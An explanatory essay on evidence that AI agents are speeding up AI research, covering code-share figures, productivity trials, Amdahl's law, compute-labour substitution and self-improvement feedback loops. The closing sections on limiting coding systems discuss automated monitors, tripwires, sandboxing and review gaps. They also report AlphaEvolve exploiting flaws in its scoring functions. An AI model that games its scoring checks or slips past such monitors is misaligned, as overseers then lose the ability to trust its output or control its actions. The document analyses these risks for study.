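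These percentages cover all of Google, most of which does not build AI models, so they bear less directly on Tallinn's prediction than Anthropic's figures do. They may also use a looser definition of AI-written code. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese summary of a research paper by Google staff, puts the share of code that AI "wrote or drafted" at over 75%, and an engineer can rewrite a draft heavily. The same summary credits more than 1% of all new code at Google to Smart Paste, a feature that adapts pasted code to the code around it, which is a much smaller task than writing a program.

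Programmers elsewhere report lower shares. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Google reported 50% that autumn, without counting code that AI had only assisted. The comparison is rough because Sonar's figure is based on estimates, but it suggests that Google used AI for more of its code than was typical.

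By October 2026 Pichai was calling the percentage "meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He has a point, since a share close to its maximum can hardly rise, however much more the agents learn to do.

Pichai preferred to talk about Argon, the Gemini 4 model that Google's engineers had been using for four weeks. In that time they had submitted 30% more code changes, and rollbacks, which reverse changes that caused trouble, had fallen by a third. If both figures are simple counts, rollbacks per change fell by almost half. But four weeks is a short time, and changes submitted in the last few days have had little chance to cause trouble. Mint also points out that the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

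The paper that HeadTopics summarises reports a more careful test. Google trained a model on its own code, review comments and records of how engineers had fixed errors, then compared it with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro in a blind trial among 29,000 of its developers. The share of AI-written lines still unchanged in the codebase after 14 days was 16.8% higher with the specialised model. That share is a better sign of useful code than the amount of code written, but the trial compared two AI models, not an AI with a person.

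### Tasks finished without help

An agent can write most of the lines in a project and still need constant correction, so Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed. It sorts the tasks into four groups (trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended) and has another copy of Claude judge the outcome. A session succeeds only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. The success rate on these tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

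Part of that rise could come from engineers learning, through daily use, what the agent is good at and how to instruct it, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. They may also become more ambitious and give it harder problems, which would lower the rate. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload cause short-term swings. Using Claude as the judge is a more serious weakness. If the agent makes a subtle mistake that the user doesn't notice, nobody corrects it, and a judge that tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes may well record a success.

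OpenAI also has an AI system classify the results of its researchers' tasks, but it groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026. It excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. It records human interventions separately from success, so a task can count as successful even if a person intervened. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included at least one intervention.

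The two companies therefore define success differently. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 80, and a person has to step in on 45 of those 80. OpenAI's method gives a success rate of 80%, while Anthropic's gives 35%. The published figures don't show that Claude needs less help than OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. But the intervention figure covers six months in which the agents were improving, so it probably overstates how often they needed help by the end.

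### Running time

OpenAI's most striking number is about activity. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so the ratio is

(total agent hours / 8) / human workdays

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and warns against reading it as three days of research. The total includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. A researcher might launch one agent in the morning, and that agent might start three more. If all four run for six hours, they add 24 hours, or three agent-workdays, even if every one of them fails.

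The ratio is also an average for the whole organisation. The researcher at the 90th percentile spends more than ten times as much on inference as the median researcher, so a minority probably accounts for much of the running time. The typical researcher may therefore have considerably fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays a day. However, OpenAI says that its data miss some of the agents' use, so the true average could be higher.

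Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, it would come to 90,000 agent-workdays a day, or about 17 for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures may not be comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic gets several times as much work out of agents as OpenAI does. One company may count an agent that is waiting for an experiment to finish while the other doesn't, and a company that splits its tasks among many small subagents will report more agents than one that gives each task to a single agent.

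Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, too many for people to approve individually. Every employee at the company would have had to approve about 9,000 per working day. Instead, an automated monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect, and people see only a tiny fraction of them. At this volume, people can review a finished piece of work, like the user in Karnofsky's example who looks at each suggested route before driving, but they can't review every step that led to it.

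### Measuring research as well as code

Programming is only part of building an AI model. Somebody has to choose the experiments, watch over the training and work out what the results mean. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list all of this work. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and it took its idea from O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O*NET's descriptions are far too general for the purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases:

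- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training, evaluations, hardware and the service to users
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

OpenAI used these phases to classify what its researchers' agents produce. In January 2026, most of this output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

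That last result is weaker evidence of human control over planning than it looks, because OpenAI measured the agents' output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Code for an experiment may run to many thousands of tokens, while advice to abandon the experiment takes a sentence, so agents could influence many decisions and still produce very little text about planning. OpenAI's direct statement that people set its research priorities is better evidence, though there is only the company's word for it.

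Anthropic adopted another part of Epoch AI's proposal, a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated a task. In September 2026 it published the first results of its R&D Automation Index, which applies the scale to its own AI research and development. Anthropic's August shares in the table below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with the shares for level 3 and for levels 0 to 2 calculated by subtraction.

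| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything | |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together | Over 64% |
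| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. The word "leads" suggests more independence than level 4 involves, because a person still makes the request and approves the output. According to Mint, a level 5 AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

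The scale may exaggerate the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months. Tasks move from level 3 to level 4 when people stop joining the pieces together and only supervise. If many similar tasks were close to that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to level 4 at about the same time. The percentage is also a poor measure of importance, because a company might let AI lead a quarter of its tasks and keep all the difficult ones for its staff.

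It also matters who does the rating. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Anthropic repeats the measurement in the same way, the trend will be more informative than any single value.

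### The research intern and the decisions people keep

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is lenient because it sets no minimum success rate and doesn't rule out help along the way. OpenAI's agents often needed help even with tasks of less than a day.

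The definition also leaves the choice of task to people. OpenAI says its staff still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which its people choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

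An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives an idea of how much AI can do within that division of labor. Researchers were studying whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and both suited the agents because the agents could tell at once whether an idea had worked. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

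Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement against its researchers' decisions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

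Those numbers overstate how well Claude chooses, because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, Claude's suggestion beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. On these results, Claude's suggestions would be better than a researcher's half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Claude would be more useful as a second opinion when a session is going badly than as a replacement for the researcher. The test also covered only choices about the next step in an investigation, not about which investigation to begin.

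The closest thing to an outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reported that METR found human researchers still in control and using AI largely as a research assistant, but saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summarised one of them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

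Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence for that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The assessment is still more credible than the company's own account, because METR saw the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions.

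Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company's researchers and its model now work "hand in hand" on the next version of the model. Later that month, Pichai agreed that agents help researchers with various parts of model development, but he thought Google was still "pretty far" from a system that improves itself without the researchers.

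## How much the AI programming speeds up AI development

An AI company writes code to get a better model sooner, but several things can reduce how much AI programming helps. Some of the extra code may be of little use. Programmers may spend the time they save on coding reviewing what the agents wrote. Even researchers who get their software sooner may have to wait for chips to run an experiment. A company could therefore merge eight times as much code and finish its next model only a little earlier.

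Karnofsky suspected in 2011 that the hard part of improving an AGI is finding a better algorithm. If so, a team that used its unfinished system as a programmer would mostly speed up the easy part.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial, with sixteen experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 40%). Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

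The slowdown, which was found with the tools of early 2025 among people working on mature projects they already knew well, no longer applies. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of employees' estimates.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and got a less definite answer. METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, equivalent to about 22% more work per hour. The interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

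The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) explains that developers had become unwilling to work without AI, but a trial like this needs a comparison group that does. The developers who expect to gain most from AI have the strongest reason to stay away, and those who take part can withhold tasks they would hate to do without it. This leaves the experiment with the work on which AI helps least. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the missing developers and tasks. Another blog post, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

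### A company that set out to double its output

A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed one software company for 28 months. It examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that programmers submit for review) by 802 developers, along with records of when and how heavily each had used AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

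The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of anything that affected the whole company at once, such as the new target. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

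The part of the gain that built up with use is less certain, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so heavy use may be partly a result of high output rather than its cause. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also warn that their own estimate is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending.

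When managers announce a target, people may meet it without doing more work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against the most obvious way of doing this, splitting each change into smaller ones. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. These figures don't measure how much the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

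AI raised output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference may help explain the slowdown METR found in mature open-source projects. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and can have little code from before 2022, so the figure for newer codebases is probably the better guide to AI companies.

Extra reviewing used up some of the time that the developers saved. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, and changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same imbalance at other organisations and cites research in which the added reviewing offset the gain in output.

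This company used far less AI than the leading AI developers do. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to roughly $19 per pull request. The median OpenAI researcher uses $856 worth of inference in about a day and a half. Heavier use might bring larger gains, but those gains might also diminish rapidly. The company's spending per developer rose about twentyfold over those nine months, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold.

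### What Anthropic's employees estimate

Anthropic has not published a trial of this kind. Its evidence is the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer and its employees' opinions. Merged code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as writing it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the agents worked alone for longer. That timing is good evidence that Claude caused the rise. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. An agent may use three hundred lines where an engineer would have used one hundred. Agents have also made low-priority jobs worth doing, and these add less than the work people were already prioritizing.

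In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, so in principle the answers exclude low-priority extras. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

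METR's trial shows roughly how large such an error can be. Its developers thought they were working at about 1.2 times their normal speed, but they were working at 0.84 times. An error of the same proportion would cut Anthropic's estimate from 4 to a little under 3. There is no reason to expect researchers with much better tools to be wrong by the same proportion, but the correction may not be small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports another METR survey, from May 2026, in which technical workers estimated their own productivity at 1.4 to 2 times its normal level.

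These are all estimates of what one person produces. A research organisation whose members each produce twice as much doesn't necessarily build its next model in half the time.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

S is the speedup of the whole job, f is the fraction of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose coding is 40% of the work of developing a model, and agents make it eight times faster. A job that used to take 100 days now takes 65, with 60 days for everything else and 5 for the coding, so the speedup is about 1.5.

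Further improvement in coding adds little. Even if the agents wrote every program instantly, the job would still take 60 days, a speedup of 1.67. Extra reviewing can also reduce the gain. If 10 of those 60 days were spent on code review, and the additional code doubled that time, the job would take 75 days and the speedup would drop to 1.33. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

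Applied to the poll, the formula implies that an eightfold speedup in coding could quadruple a researcher's whole output only if coding had filled 86% of the researcher's time beforehand. Few researchers can have spent that much of their time coding, so either agents now speed up much besides coding, or the respondents overestimated, or both.

Agents seem to be spreading to other work, such as monitoring OpenAI's training runs. That raises f, the share of the work they do, which matters more than k, their speed relative to people, once coding is fast. In the 100-day example, making the agents sixteen times faster than people instead of eight raises the speedup only from 1.54 to 1.6. If they stay eight times faster but learn to do 80% of the work, the speedup rises to 3.3.

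Anthropic argues that f could go very high because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It puts choosing the direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, automating the rest could speed up development at most twentyfold. Karnofsky's 2011 view amounts to saying that the search for better algorithms is most of the job and that agents can't do it. The two positions differ over how much of that search is routine trial and error. The weak-supervision experiment described earlier supports Anthropic's position where people have chosen the problem and the scoring in advance.

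Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same way. A team that can get code written quickly will change its methods, for example by building three versions of a component and keeping the best, so the formula can understate the benefit. It can also overstate the benefit, because "everything else" includes time when everyone is idle, waiting for a training run to finish.

Even a 1.5-fold speedup is a strong reason to use the system. It turns a nine-month project into a six-month one, and Karnofsky had thought that even a one-week lead might be decisive for the owner of an AGI. Ordinary competition would therefore be enough for Tallinn's prediction to hold, without runaway self-improvement.

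### Whether more labour can make up for fewer chips

AI research uses chips as well as people, and a company can copy agents much faster than it can obtain more chips. The speedup therefore depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments. A team with plenty of labour can design each experiment more carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them and learn more from small trials. But it may instead produce more good ideas than it has the computing power to test.

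Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ sets the relative importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, computing power limits the amount of research, however much labour the company adds. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ), and each extra unit of labour still increases research, but by less than the one before.

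The table below shows how much research grows when a company multiplies its labour but keeps its computing power for experiments fixed. Labour has a weight of one-third, in line with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models.

| Elasticity (σ) | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
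| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.8 | 20 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5 the function has the same form as Amdahl's law, with labour's weight in place of f. If a company's labour becomes four times as productive, as Anthropic's researchers estimated, the gain in research is fairly modest at every elasticity in the table. The elasticity matters far more once AI labour is extremely plentiful, so we can't learn much from companies' experience to date about what AI labour will do later.

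Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more computing per employee as chips become cheaper relative to pay. How strongly it responds reveals σ, through the equation

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of computing. If a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing leads a company to buy 2.6% more computing per employee, σ is 2.6. That is close to what they found: 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing.

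Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they changed one assumption and counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power. As the leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs a larger experiment, so the same amount of computing power allows fewer useful tests. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

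Neither number deserves much confidence. The data cover 27 company-years and end in 2024, before agents did much of the work. The employee counts include people who do no research. The weakest data are for the computing used in experiments, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90% of research computing and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong, since a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never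 changed.

OpenAI's recent figures can't settle the question either. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as one would expect if agents were removing obstacles, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. It adds that computing power may become a more important limit as others diminish.

Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though the starting share was presumably tiny.

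All this concerns whether labour can replace chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a separate question, whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves aside limits on experiments and training. The companies sound increasingly confident that AI labour can do so. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

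### When faster research feeds on itself

The self-improvement loop that Tallinn described doesn't have to accelerate. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and progress slows if the difficulty grows faster than the AI's ability.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the balance in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI has taken over all AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. The first doubling therefore takes two months. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers, which takes two researchers three months, and the one after that needs eighteen, which takes four researchers four and a half months. Progress then keeps slowing.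 If the second doubling needs only three papers instead, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, the doublings would become infinitely fast after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would intervene.

Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to software research (r here), the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Slowing progress could still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

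Forethought cites estimates of r from several fields:

- **Image recognition:** 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4
- **Computer chess:** 0.8
- **Learning games from less data:** 1.6
- **Linear programming, a method of optimisation:** 1.1
- **Solvers for logical satisfiability problems:** 3.5

Most of these estimates are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that a software-only explosion is plausible. But the estimates generally measure research effort by the number of researchers, who also had more computing power each year. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, r would be lower than estimated when the number of chips is fixed. Eth and Davidson consider both the chip shortage and the months it takes to train each new model. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the feedback loop could ease both constraints.

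That reply works only if labour and computing are good substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that progress would run away even with a fixed human staff. They consider this fairly implausible, so their two conflicting estimates of σ lead to opposite forecasts.

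Full automation has not happened, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough with people still in it. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any additional people or chips. Their condition is

r × u × c > 1

where r is again the return to research, u is the proportional gain in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable, and c links better algorithms to capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They set r at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has roughly tripled, and they estimate c at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again.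 For that, each point has to raise it by about 15%.

They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points. With METR's survey figures of 1.4 to 2 times, each point has added only 2% to 4%. The fourfold figure also overstates the gain to research, because it covers only people's work and research needs chips too.

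The conclusion that the loop is still too weak seems right on these numbers, but it is not robust. An average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is over the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, which lowers the threshold in their formula from 15% to about 7%. But the recent surge in computing for agents means that research effort is probably growing faster than they assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. They believe that the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

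An acceleration might also stop soon after it began. Agents make the fastest progress on work that is easy to check, such as improving the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip. If those routines already run at half their maximum possible efficiency, agents can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. Agents could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving much at other jobs. An AI company's research would then speed up, but its customers would notice little change.

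Better models also help the company by bringing in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The 15% threshold does not account for this slower feedback loop.

The most important unknown is u, the gain in research from a slightly better model, and only the developers can measure it well. Cunningham and colleagues ask for randomised trials. A company could run one by giving each new model to half of its research teams a month early and comparing their progress with that of the other teams.

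## Ways to limit a coding system to safe tasks

An AI company can gain a lot from AI programming even without runaway self-improvement, so its managers have to decide which uses to allow. In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky predicted that teams would use an early AGI in any way that was clearly "safe". He put the word in quotation marks and gave two examples, but he didn't define it.

A workable definition of clearly safe use is based on what would happen if the system produced the worst output it could. A way of using the system rules out a particular harm if even that output can't cause it, because a person, a test or a missing permission would prevent it. The use is clearly safe if the developer can establish beforehand that it rules out every harm they could neither tolerate nor undo. Nobody then has to guess what the system is inclined to do. Bounded use doesn't automatically meet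 this standard, because bad work may pass the test that people set in advance.

### Four arrangements

Developers use coding systems in roughly four ways, listed here from the least freedom to the most.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Harm it rules out | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied suggestions | A question and some pasted code | Text | The person who copies and runs it | Direct action on any system | Someone runs code they have misunderstood |
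| Scored search | A starting program and a scoring program | The program with the best score | The scoring program at each step, a person at the end | Live use of code that nobody has accepted | Programs that exploit gaps in the score |
| Reviewed edits | A request and a copy of the codebase | A proposed change | A reviewer, for each change | Unapproved changes to the shared code | Flaws that the reviewer misses |
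| Standing permissions | A goal, a budget and access to systems | Actions on real systems, and instructions to other agents | The agent, within its permissions | Actions that the permissions block | Harmful use of the actions they allow |

The order reflects the range of work the system can take on. Scored search allows more work without review than reviewed edits do, because the system may try thousands of programs before a person looks at one. But it can work only on problems for which people have already defined a numerical score.

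Karnofsky's two examples cover three of these arrangements. The first, asking the system for improvements and considering them, involves either copied suggestions or reviewed edits. The second, specialised improvement loops, involves scored searches.

Having programmers copy in the system's suggestions themselves protects a company only to the extent that they understand the code. If a programmer pastes in forty lines without reading them, the code will do whatever it would have done if an agent had installed it.

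The reviewer of an agent's edits sees the proposed change but not necessarily everything the agent did while preparing it. An agent that tests its work on a machine with access to customers' data can do damage before any review begins, so it also needs an isolated place to work. Review can also miss bugs. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a useful gain, since the checks of the time had missed all of those bugs, but the new reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

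Standing permissions sort actions by type, but whether an action is harmful often depends on the circumstances. An agent allowed to stop a crashed training job can usually stop a healthy one too. Engineers can confine the agent to one cluster or limit its spending, but an agent looking for an unfamiliar fault needs permission to try things that nobody listed. In 2011, Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from the norm. Automated monitors now screen agents' actions for a similar purpose, but they can stop only those they classify as harmful.

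### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the most detailed example of a scored search. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to improve a program step by step. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what counts as a good solution, and the system searches for one.

An engineer starts with a complete program, however crude, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The engineer also writes a scoring function h, which runs a version of the program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

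1. It draws a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt for a Gemini model.
3. The model writes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to make a new program.
5. An evaluator runs the new program and calculates h.
6. The program and its score go into the database.

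The evaluator can start with small, easy tests and give harder ones only to programs that do well. The database keeps some variety so the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

The markers restrict which lines AlphaEvolve can rewrite, but not what the rewritten lines can do. A marked block could contain code that deletes files or opens a network connection, and the evaluator runs it before anyone has read it. The machine that runs the candidates therefore has to provide the protection, and it should have no important files and no network access.

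According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini, which made that routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version couldn't have saved more than that. Optimizing such routines also took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a case of an AI system helping to train its successors, although a 1% gain is far too small to set off the cycle that Tallinn described.

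AlphaEvolve also produced a short rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip as well.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google's own accounts of the system's successes, and they don't show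 how often it failed.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers in most cases and improved on them in several. It also exploited mistakes in the scoring, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere. A scoring program that checks only a finite set of points will accept a function that drops below zero between them, and a search for high scores is likely to find such a function.

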